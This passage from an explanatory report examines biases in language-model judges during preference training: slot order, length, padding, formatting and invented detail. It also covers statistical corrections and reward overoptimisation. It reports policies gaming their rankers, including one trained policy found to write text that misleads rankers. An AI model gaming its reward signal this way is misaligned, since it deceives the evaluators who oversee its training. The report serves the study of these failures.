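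The method that worked best combined the Equal option with reflection. The ranker first wrote an analysis of each summary under four criteria (consistency with the article, informativeness, coherence and fluency). It then compared the summaries on each criterion, with Equal as a possible answer. The table compares the result with two forced-choice methods:

| Ranker | Article's place | Overall quality, forced choice | Each criterion, forced choice | Each criterion, reflection and Equal | Same winner in both orders |
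|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | before | 28.0% | 73.8% | 36.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | after | 45.9% | 82.2% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | before | 27.1% | 40.3% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | after | 48.6% | 49.9% | 27.8% | 13.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | before | 25.2% | 32.8% | 11.4% | 25.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | after | 23.7% | 34.1% | 12.1% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | before | 53.2% | 40.3% | 18.1% | 23.2% |
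| DeepSeek-V3.1 | after | 32.7% | 37.5% | 13.0% | 29.2% |

The first three columns of percentages show inconsistent pairs, and the last shows how often the combined method produced a clear winner.

Zarei and colleagues report that the combined method reduced position bias by 44% to 65% relative to forced choices on each criterion. Those forced choices were usually less consistent than a single question about overall quality. Compared with the single question, the combined method still did better in seven settings, but it did worse for GPT-4o-mini with the article first.

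Much of the improvement comes from the rankers answering Equal. They did so in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons, and named the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29%. The median inconsistency rate was 4.0% for fluency, where the summaries were often equally good, but 42.7% for informativeness. Ranking the tenant's letters is closer to judging informativeness, because the ranker has to detect that letter A leaves out the date the boiler failed.

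The study has no human labels, so it shows that verdicts became more consistent but not that they became more accurate. A ranker that always answered Equal would be perfectly consistent but could not help select an output.

### Correcting for the slot effect

Cai and colleagues use statistics to remove the slot effect after the ranker has judged the pairs. They estimate one slot effect for each ranker together with its quality scores. This doesn't always require judging a pair twice. Suppose a ranker sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. Adding the log-odds in favour of the first letter in each comparison gives

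(g_A − g_B + b) + (g_B − g_C + b) + (g_C − g_A + b) = 3b

where g_A, g_B and g_C are the letters' quality scores. The scores cancel and only the slot effect remains. In practice a program sees verdicts rather than exact log-odds, so it needs many comparisons to estimate b well.

Cai and colleagues tested the method by collecting over 410,000 judgments from 21 rankers on three sets of chatbot answers and comparing the resulting scores with human votes. They then made the test harder by showing nearly all pairs in only one order and adding eight artificial rankers that chose by position alone. A model that ignored the order became much less accurate, while their model remained stable.

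The method scores chatbots over many prompts, so it doesn't determine which of two letters is better. An operator with access to label probabilities could avoid the second call by estimating b from past comparisons and subtracting it from new ones. That would work only if the slot effect were the same for every pair, and the summary study suggests that it depends at least on the prompt's layout.

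*BayesJudge* combines verdicts from language models and people, and returns probabilities for a win, a loss and a tie. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, it recovered the position effects that Zhang and colleagues had built into two artificial rankers. When the data included only one order of each pair, its estimates stayed wrong.

With real summaries, disagreement about quality remained after position bias was removed. Zhang and colleagues had their system predict people's labels on test pairs without seeing those people's votes on them. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to the labels from other people raised accuracy from 43.7% to 65.3% for experts, but lowered it from 68.9% to 42.3% for crowdworkers. A ranker without position bias may still share the preferences of one group of people and not another.

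Developers can also train a ranker to give the same verdict in both orders. Cai and colleagues cite *FairJudge* (2026) as an example of reducing position bias through training, and Norman and colleagues describe early results from specialised judge models as promising. With training, developers would do the extra work once, before use, rather than at every comparison.

### What remains after a swap

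Suppose the slot effect is larger than every quality gap among the four boiler letters, and the program always shows the earlier letter first. The ranker picks the first slot every time, so A gets three wins, B two, C one and D none. This result only repeats the order of the list, but in training it would produce the same advantages, from 1.34 to −1.34, as a clear ranking based on quality.

If the judge compares each pair in both orders, all six pairs tie and every letter gets 1.5 points. This cancels the slot effect, so letter A is no longer rewarded for being first in the list. But every advantage is now zero, so the twelve calls give the policy no training signal. If the slot effect is smaller, judging both orders preserves the verdicts between letters that clearly differ in quality, while close pairs such as B and D still tie.

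A verdict that stays the same when the candidates are swapped may still be a guess. A ranker that chooses at random on each call will pick the same candidate in both orders for about half the pairs. Some of the apparently stable winners among close candidates will therefore be accidental.

Some of the remaining ties reflect real disagreement. Zhang and colleagues compared how uncertain their system's verdicts were with how much eight human raters disagreed about the same summaries. The rank correlation was 0.40, and human disagreement was about twice as high in the most uncertain fifth of pairs as in the least uncertain fifth. When people disagree about a pair, a tie may be the best available answer.

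Position bias wastes comparisons, but the policy can do little to exploit it if the program assigns slots at random, because what the policy writes doesn't affect whether its letter gets the favoured slot.

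## Length bias

A policy controls the length of its letter but not the slot the letter gets. If a ranker favours longer text, the policy can get a higher rank just by writing more.

A preference for longer text isn't always an error, though. Letter B is better than letter A because it gives the date the boiler failed, which also makes it longer. Suppose letter D runs to two pages only because its second page repeats the first. A ranker that picks the longer letter in both comparisons is right about B and wrong about D, but a count of how often the longer letter wins doesn't distinguish the two choices.

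People also tend to rate longer text higher, so human preferences don't settle the matter. AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model, originally made no correction for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the test's developers had found similar biases in people. The test's public leaderboard later showed that chatbots could gain far more from the ranker's biases than they probably could have from human ones.

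Excess length is easier to define when a question has a short right answer. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, compare each response with the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient:

excess = max(0, L − L₀)

Here L is the length of the response in characters and L₀ is the length of the shortest sufficient answer. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, L₀ is 8, the length of "Canberra", and a 60-character sentence has an excess of 52. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or removed prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer. Most requests for a letter to a landlord would cause such disagreement, since readers differ on whether a polite opening is necessary.

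### What each kind of test can detect

For open-ended text, researchers have used four main designs:

| Design | What the extra length contains | What a preference for the longer text means |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs | Whatever the policies happened to write | Bias and better content, mixed together |
| Padding | Elaboration without new facts | Bias, if readers gain nothing from the elaboration |
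| Truncation | Content that the shorter text lacks | Little, because an accurate ranker also prefers the longer text |
| Length-matched candidates | Almost nothing | A preference for something other than length |

A truncation test is useful mainly alongside a padding test. A ranker that always picks the longer text scores 100% on truncation, so a high score there doesn't rule out length bias. But a ranker that rejects padding might favor short answers in general, and the truncation test would reveal this.

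### Early findings

In 2023, Saito and colleagues reported that GPT-4 tended to favour longer answers when quality was comparable. That year, Singhal and colleagues studied how length correlates with reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Borisov and colleagues describe a stricter test by Chiang and Lee from 2024, which used questions whose answers were already in the prompt. Chatbots often responded with long, unnecessary calculations, and GPT-4 preferred these responses even when they were wrong and a short one was right.

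*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines whether rankers reward length itself or the information that usually comes with it. The paper treats a response's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers correctness, consistency and tone, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, measured by its conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt).

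To test this, they changed GPT-4's answers and had GPT-4 compare each changed answer with the original. An answer pasted three times in a row lost to the single copy more often than it won. Long answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly. Answers written with instructions to be comprehensive beat the originals, and concise answers lost to them. GPT-4 therefore didn't reward length as such, at least when the padding was this crude.

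Entropy is an imperfect measure of useful information, because an irrelevant anecdote is also hard to predict. The experiments by Hu and colleagues also show how easily a policy can raise its win rate without learning anything. When they told GPT-4 to write detailed, relevant and logical answers, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50.0% to 70.2% on AlpacaEval. GPT-4 was the judge, so this doesn't show that readers would have wanted the extra detail.

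### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval was sensitive to instructions about how detailed to be. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3%, and it fell to 22.9% when they told the model to be concise.

They correct for this with a regression that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It models the probability that chatbot m beats baseline b on prompt x as

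P(m beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Q + L + D))

where

Q = θₘ − θ_b

L = φ · tanh((lengthₘ − length_b) / s)

D = (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ

Q is the general gap in quality between the two models. L is the effect of length, where s is the standard deviation of the length differences and φ is the strength of the effect. Because tanh flattens out, lengthening an already very long answer changes little. D accounts for prompts that are unusually easy or hard for the baseline, where γₓ is the difficulty of prompt x.

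The fitting program first estimates each prompt's difficulty from all the chatbots on the leaderboard. It then estimates Q, φ and ψ separately for each chatbot, so adding a new one doesn't change the old results. Finally, it sets L to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all prompts.

Suppose a chatbot has Q = −0.2 and φ = 1, and leave out D. The model then predicts these win rates:

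| Length compared with the baseline's answer | L | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation shorter | −0.76 | 28% |
| Equal | 0 | 45% |
| One standard deviation longer | 0.76 | 64% |
| Two standard deviations longer | 0.96 | 68% |

If the chatbot usually writes answers one or two standard deviations longer than the baseline's, its raw win rate is about 66%. Its length-controlled win rate is 45%, which puts it behind the baseline.

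On the real leaderboard, the correction made the baseline model's win rate much less sensitive to instructions about length, with a range from 41.9% for concise answers to 51.6% for detailed ones. Chatbots with short answers gained most, and an older GPT-4 version rose twenty places. Three leading models named after PairRM, a pairwise reward model, wrote longer answers than the baseline and each fell eight places.

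The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Only 38 chatbots were in both rankings, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so the evidence is only suggestive. Nobody had removed length effects from the votes, so if the improvement is real, GPT-4 rewarded length more than the voters did.

Dubois and colleagues also tested two simpler corrections. Length balancing averages the win rate on prompts where the chatbot's answer is longer with the win rate where it is shorter. Length normalisation divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. In the table, sensitivity is the relative spread of win rates across concise, standard and detailed answers, and the last column shows how many points a chatbot could gain by cutting its bad answers down to a few characters:

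| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to length instructions | Gain from truncating bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length balancing | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length normalisation | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |

The truncation trick works because it makes bad answers short, so the regression attributes their losses to length. With truncated answers, GPT-4's raw win rate was 3.7%, but its length-controlled rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw rate.

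The same mechanism can remove real differences in quality from the win rate. Suppose a chatbot gives the date the boiler failed in its longer letters but omits it from its shorter ones, and the ranker prefers the letters with the date. The regression accounts for length but not for the date, so it attributes the date's value to length. The corrected win rate therefore understates the quality of a chatbot whose answers are longer because they are more complete.

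### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik used both padding and truncation. The padding test has 50 pairs, each with an answer (64 words on average) and a version that Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded without adding facts (178 words on average). An unbiased ranker should declare a tie, so a ranker's score is the share of pairs on which it picks the longer text minus the share on which it picks the shorter one. In the truncation test, a program cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length.

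| Ranker | Padding, plain prompt | Padding, reasoning | Padding, combined prompt | Complete answer chosen, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that length bias differs between model families, with Claude Sonnet 4 preferring concise answers. According to one summary line in the paper, all five models preferred the shorter text, but this conflicts with the paper's figures, which Soumik recalculated after an earlier version confused the longer answer with the answer in the first slot.

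With 50 pairs, the margin of error is up to 0.28. The preference for longer text is therefore clear for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro and borderline for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent with no preference, so the evidence that Claude prefers concise answers is weak.

Contrary to the design, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test, the longer text was the one without padding. People also didn't check whether the elaboration was worthless. A reader who doesn't understand a 64-word answer may find the 178-word version helpful.

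Elaboration may also explain why these rankers favored padded answers when GPT-4 had rejected them in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. Text that appears three times is easy to detect, but a ranker must compare the two answers sentence by sentence to detect that a fluent explanation adds no facts.

### Better prompts can make length bias worse

The padding tests were part of a larger comparison of nine prompting strategies, including an order swap, step-by-step reasoning, a rubric, repeated calls, a panel of different models, a reference answer and combinations of these. The combined prompt in the table uses an order swap, reasoning and a rubric, and it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's conflicting verdicts in the position bias tests.

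That prompt raised the preference for longer text in four of the five rankers. The most striking change was in GPT-4o, which went from −0.04 to +0.28. Two of the rubric's five criteria are completeness and depth of reasoning, and a more elaborate answer may look better on both. But reasoning alone raised GPT-4o's score to +0.26, so the rubric can't be the whole explanation. Soumik found no strategy that consistently reduced length bias across the rankers.

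Overall agreement with the correct or human labels changed as follows:

| Ranker | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, reasoning | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, reasoning | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
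| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |

Soumik's main practical claim is that a mid-priced model with the right prompt can outperform more expensive ones. With the combined prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.0% on MT-Bench and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 69.5%. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so the evidence supports a claim of similar accuracy at about a fifteenth of the price.

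Some of the gain from the combined prompt may come from ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 4% ties with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined one. Calling more ties can raise agreement with people without improving the ranker's choices between two answers. On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, the combined prompt lowered three rankers' scores, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell by 13 points. Reasoning alone never lowered agreement in the table, so it is the safer default, but operators who adopt it should check its effect on length bias.

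### Why other recent results disagree

Before Zarei and colleagues controlled the length of their news summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the pairs on which the ranker gave a clear verdict, and winners were 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. They then had the policies rewrite each summary until it was within 10% of a target length. After each attempt, a program counted the words and gave the policy the difference from the target. With the rewritten summaries, the longer one won only 57% of the time.

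The 74% overstates the bias if longer summaries were also better, and thirteen words are enough to add another fact from the article. The policies also differed in how well they kept to the target length, with 60% of gpt-oss-120b's first drafts within the limit but only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's. If the policies that wrote more also summarised better, part of the advantage came from the policy rather than the length.

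After the rewriting, winners were about one word longer than losers, but the correlation between length and winning fell only from 0.25 to 0.16. A one-word difference can hardly affect the ranking, so the remaining correlation probably reflects something correlated with length, such as which policy wrote the summary. This may also explain part of the original 0.25.

Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias in their 21 rankers. On MT-Bench, the correlation between each ranker's verdicts and the difference in length was between 0.0004 and 0.0103. They conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023, but warn against generalising beyond their prompt.

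These values are suspiciously small. Even if length and verdict were unrelated, correlations over 2,391 pairs would typically differ from zero by about 0.02 by chance, or 0.015 if both orders of each pair count separately. More than half of the 21 values are 0.003 or less. An accurate ranker should also show some positive correlation on natural pairs, because longer answers often contain more.

A mismatch in how the program records the two orders could produce correlations this close to zero. Suppose letter D is a page longer than letter B, and the ranker picks D in both orders. If the program records length by slot but the winner by name, the length difference is plus one page in one order and minus one page in the other, while the verdict is "D" both times. The two observations then cancel, however strongly the ranker favours length. Whatever the cause, these correlations are too close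 to zero to be evidence that length bias has disappeared.

### Answers that only look more informative

Matching the answers' lengths doesn't remove a related error. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied rankers that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, which the picture doesn't show. One answer correctly says so, while the other invents a name and says it is inscribed on a bench. The ranker chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

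Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide, without seeing the picture, which answer in each pair was more informative. They then measured how much less accurate each ranker was on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer than on the other pairs. On one benchmark, this gap persisted after they made the answers equally long, falling from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

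This difference is only partly a bias. People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of the pairs, so a ranker that can't read the picture well would do best by picking that answer. But in training, such a ranker would reward invented detail. A letter that cites a false repair deadline looks more informative than one without a deadline, even when the two letters are the same length.

In their remedy, the ranker first writes a corrected version of the candidates, removing claims that the picture doesn't support, and then compares each candidate with it. This reduced the difference by up to 17% and raised accuracy by up to 9.8%. The corrected version stays as detailed as the candidates so that the ranker doesn't reject true details along with false ones. A similar check on the letters would require the text of the law and the tenant's request, since the ranker can't correct a wrong deadline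 without access to the right one.

### Formatting

Long answers often contain headings, bullet points and bold text, so a preference for formatting can look like length bias. Soumik tested for this preference with 50 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple notation for such formatting. Each pair appeared in both orders. On a scale where +1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama 3.3 70B +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

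Soumik calls formatting the dominant bias and says it exceeds length bias in every model. The figures support this for four of the five models, but Llama 3.3 70B scores slightly higher for padding (+0.44) than for formatting.

To find out whether markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, or +0.14 on the same scale. On those pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 3.3 70B 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and a third volunteer's answers were unusable because that person chose the first response every time. There are too few judgments to measure precisely how much people like markdown, but the gap for the Gemini models is too large to be explained by the small sample.

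The preference also depends on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics, but their scores for creative writing were only +0.25 and 0.00. GPT-4o preferred prose for creative writing, at −0.45. For a letter to a landlord, formatting may therefore matter less than the averages suggest.

Removing all formatting before the ranker sees the candidates would stop it from favoring bullet points for their appearance, but would also hide a useful numbered list of repairs or make code hard to read. Having the ranker reason step by step preserves the formatting and reduced Claude Sonnet 4's score from +0.68 to +0.49, so much of the preference remained. A length-controlled regression doesn't solve the problem either. If longer answers have more bullet points, the regression attributes the effect of the bullet points to length unless it includes a separate term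 for formatting, which Dubois and colleagues note researchers could add.

### Scalar reward models that penalise length

Scalar reward models can have length bias too, although they never compare candidates. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school mathematics, where an answer can become longer while staying correct. For each question they took a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a rewritten correct solution of about 477 words. The table shows how often each model gave the correct solution the higher reward:

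| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution | Long correct solution after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, a model from 2023, gave long solutions higher scores because of their length, but couldn't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one of similar length. The four newer models are biased against long answers. Their developers curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and the models now often rank a wrong answer above a long correct one. Some of the drop in the long solutions' scores could be justified, because a small language model rewrote the solutions and may have introduced mistakes.

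The same four newer models penalise long correct answers, yet their rewards rise with length on the varied answers in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Correlations on natural text can therefore be misleading evidence that a model rewards length, and a correction based on them alone might make these models penalise long correct answers even more.

### Removing length from the reward

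Fein and colleagues' remedy changes the model's internal representation of a candidate. Before a scalar reward model outputs its number, it represents the text as a long list of values, h. The researchers average these lists for long correct solutions and for short ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. The result, p, is the direction in which the representation moves when a solution gets longer. They then remove that direction:

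h′ = h − (p · h)p

The model computes the reward from h′ instead of h. This needs no retraining, and it can correct a bias toward either long or short outputs because it removes the model's information about length. In the mathematics test, it restored most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models and left their accuracy on short solutions almost unchanged.

It also removes other information that lies in the same direction. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues describe performance as preserved because the loss stayed within five points, but five points is a generous margin when the five best models on the leaderboard are only about that far apart. DeBERTa's accuracy on long correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6% because it relied on little besides length.

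For open-ended prompts, the researchers built p from the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. Unlike the rewritten mathematics solutions, these responses differ in content as well as length. If the longer letters more often contain the date the boiler failed, removing p may also weaken the model's preference for letters that include it.

An earlier type of correction estimates how reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. This can go wrong when the ranker chooses among candidates for one prompt. Suppose letters have about 200 words and a reward of 1, while essays have about 1,000 words and a reward of 3. Across both groups, reward rises by 0.0025 per word. Subtracting that trend lowers the score of a 300-word letter by 0.25 points relative to a 200-word letter, even if the model has no preference for length among letters.

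Fein and colleagues found this pattern in a test with 64 candidates per prompt. The correction across prompts reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12, and the correlation was now negative for four of the five models. Removing p reduced the average strength within prompts to 0.04.

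The corrections had little effect on best-of-64 selection. In mathematics, average accuracy was 62.1% without correction, 62.8% after removing p and 61.2% with the correction across prompts. The improvement from removing p came almost entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. No other model changed by more than 0.2 points. Ordinary candidates for the same question probably differ much less in length than the deliberately lengthened solutions, so the bias has less influence on which one is selected.

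### Comparing at equal length or charging for words

Hu and colleagues propose matching lengths instead of correcting scores. Their version of AlpacaEval compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, so a chatbot gains nothing by writing more than a short reference. But this also stops the test from penalising unnecessary length. Letter D would be compared with another two-page letter and might win, though the tenant needs only one page. Zarei and colleagues instead rewrote the candidates to a common length, which means the ranker no longer judges what the policy wrote. Cutting D to one page probably improves it, but lengthening A to one page may just add padding.

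The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty for every word from the reward. Suppose letter A has 100 words and a reward of 0.80, B has 150 words and 0.90, and D has 600 words and 0.95. A penalty of 0.001 per word leaves A with 0.70, B with 0.75 and D with 0.35, so B wins. A penalty of 0.003 leaves them with 0.50, 0.45 and −0.85, so A wins even though it lacks the date. The right penalty depends on the prompt, since a research report needs more words than a letter.

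An operator can avoid deciding how much to penalise length by using it only to break ties. The ranker first decides whether two letters contain the same useful information, and the program picks the shorter one if they do. This chooses B over D but leaves B ahead of A. It works only if the ranker can recognise equal content. With Soumik's padded answers, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro often picked the longer text instead of declaring a tie.

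## What optimisation does to the ranker's errors

Suppose a ranker slightly overrates letters that cite a statute. In a single comparison this rarely matters, because it changes the result only when the two letters are otherwise close. The error affects the result more often in best-of-16 selection. If one letter in ten cites a statute, a batch of sixteen contains at least one such letter 81% of the time, and the ranker puts it first whenever it is close to the best. The top-ranked letter therefore wins partly because of its quality and partly because of errors in its favour. Training then makes letters that cite a statute more common.

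### Random and systematic error

A simple model splits a candidate's score into three parts:

s = q + bL + e

Here q is the candidate's quality, L is its length compared with the average for its prompt, b is the ranker's preference for length, and e is random error that nothing in the text predicts.

Random error makes selection less effective because some candidates win by luck. But it doesn't favour any particular kind of letter, and in the normal model used earlier for selection, sampling more candidates never lowers the expected quality of the pick.

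The length term makes the outputs systematically longer. If scores correlate with length at 0.25 within a prompt, the top-ranked of sixteen candidates is on average 0.25 × 1.77, or 0.44, standard deviations longer than a random one. For letters that average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, that is 22 extra words, which an operator would hardly notice.

Best-of-n applies this push only once, since the policy stays the same for the next prompt. Training repeats it at every step, each time starting from a policy that already writes longer letters. If each round moved the average by the full 0.44 standard deviations, ten rounds would turn 200-word letters into 420-word letters. Real updates are much smaller, but a training run has hundreds or thousands of them. Random errors also affect each update, but in different directions. Suppose every update adds a constant 0.01 standard deviations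 of length and a random change of about 0.05 in either direction. After 1,000 updates, the constant part adds 10 standard deviations, while the random part typically adds or removes about 1.6.

A ranker may be right to favour longer letters at first, because they are more likely to include useful details such as the date the boiler failed. Once every letter gives that date, further length is mostly repetition, but the ranker may still reward it. Optimisation thus moves outputs away from the texts on which the ranker was tested.

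Position error behaves like random error if the program assigns candidates to slots at random. Some developers balance the slots exactly. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), sixteen candidates form a ring and the ranker compares only neighbours, with each candidate appearing once in each slot. This takes 16 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120.

### Overoptimisation

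Researchers measure how far selection or training has moved a policy by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. Order all the texts the policy might write for a prompt from worst to best according to the ranker, and let u be the share of them that a given text beats. A single sample has a u spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so

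KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

because log u averages −1/n for the best of n. The result is 0.64 for four candidates, 1.84 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand. Ties and random errors make the actual change smaller.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this measure to study what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a scalar reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against one of these smaller models and measured the result with the gold model.

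The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the best n is about 12, and by about 1,400 candidates the whole gain is gone.

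This fall is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed random error can't explain it, because with such error the gold score would rise more slowly than the small model's score but never fall.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. For the same gain, reinforcement learning moved the policy much further from its starting point in KL divergence than best-of-n did, so KL divergence can't be used to compare the two methods. Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve to such methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score.

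Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the largest possible gain in quality is

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit. Extra data raises it very slowly, because doubling the gain requires roughly the fourth power of pM.

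An experiment tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold score grew roughly with √log M. But log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model, so the results are stronger evidence against fast growth than for the exact curve. The experiment also reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy.

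### Training with one ranker and testing with another

Recent experiments repeat Gao and colleagues' design with language models as rankers. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the gold ranker was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons before it gives a score from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores, either by giving a score directly or by writing out their reasoning first. They then used these smaller rankers to reward three policies for up to 1,200 steps, and used the gold ranker to score the results on 1,000 held-out prompts.

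With rankers that didn't reason, most policies eventually received the maximum training reward of 9, while their gold scores rose and then dropped sharply. A larger ranker delayed the drop and raised the peak but didn't prevent it. With reasoning rankers of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising. The table compares this with each ranker's agreement with the gold ranker before policy training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but with credit for near misses):

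| Ranker | Agreement with gold | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | falls |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | falls |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | falls |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold ranker | 85.9 | rises |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold ranker | 89.3 | rises |

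Agreement on a fixed test set did not predict the outcome. The 14B ranker with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still failed, while a 4B ranker with lower agreement succeeded. Reasoning was not enough without examples of the gold ranker's reasoning. Pairwise rankers showed the same difference between reasoning and no reasoning, but training with them took about six times as long.

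A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning ranker also did well on ArenaHard, where GPT-4.1 was the judge. It scored 89.6% in creative writing, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3. But when the researchers read more than 100 of the policy's outputs, they found it had learned to write text that misleads rankers. The rising gold scores therefore don't show that training with reasoning rankers produced better answers.

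Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got nearly the opposite result in creative writing. Their gold ranker, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Reddit votes for stories, gave verdicts without reasoning. Smaller reasoning rankers matched its verdicts on human-written stories more often than answer-only rankers did. The researchers then trained policies by online DPO, in which the ranker judges new pairs from the current policy throughout training.

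Answer-only rankers produced policies with higher gold ratings than reasoning rankers did in seven of eight matched settings, by an average of 126 Elo points at the peak. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning rankers also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only rankers. In a separate test of reasoning rankers trained for different lengths of time, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

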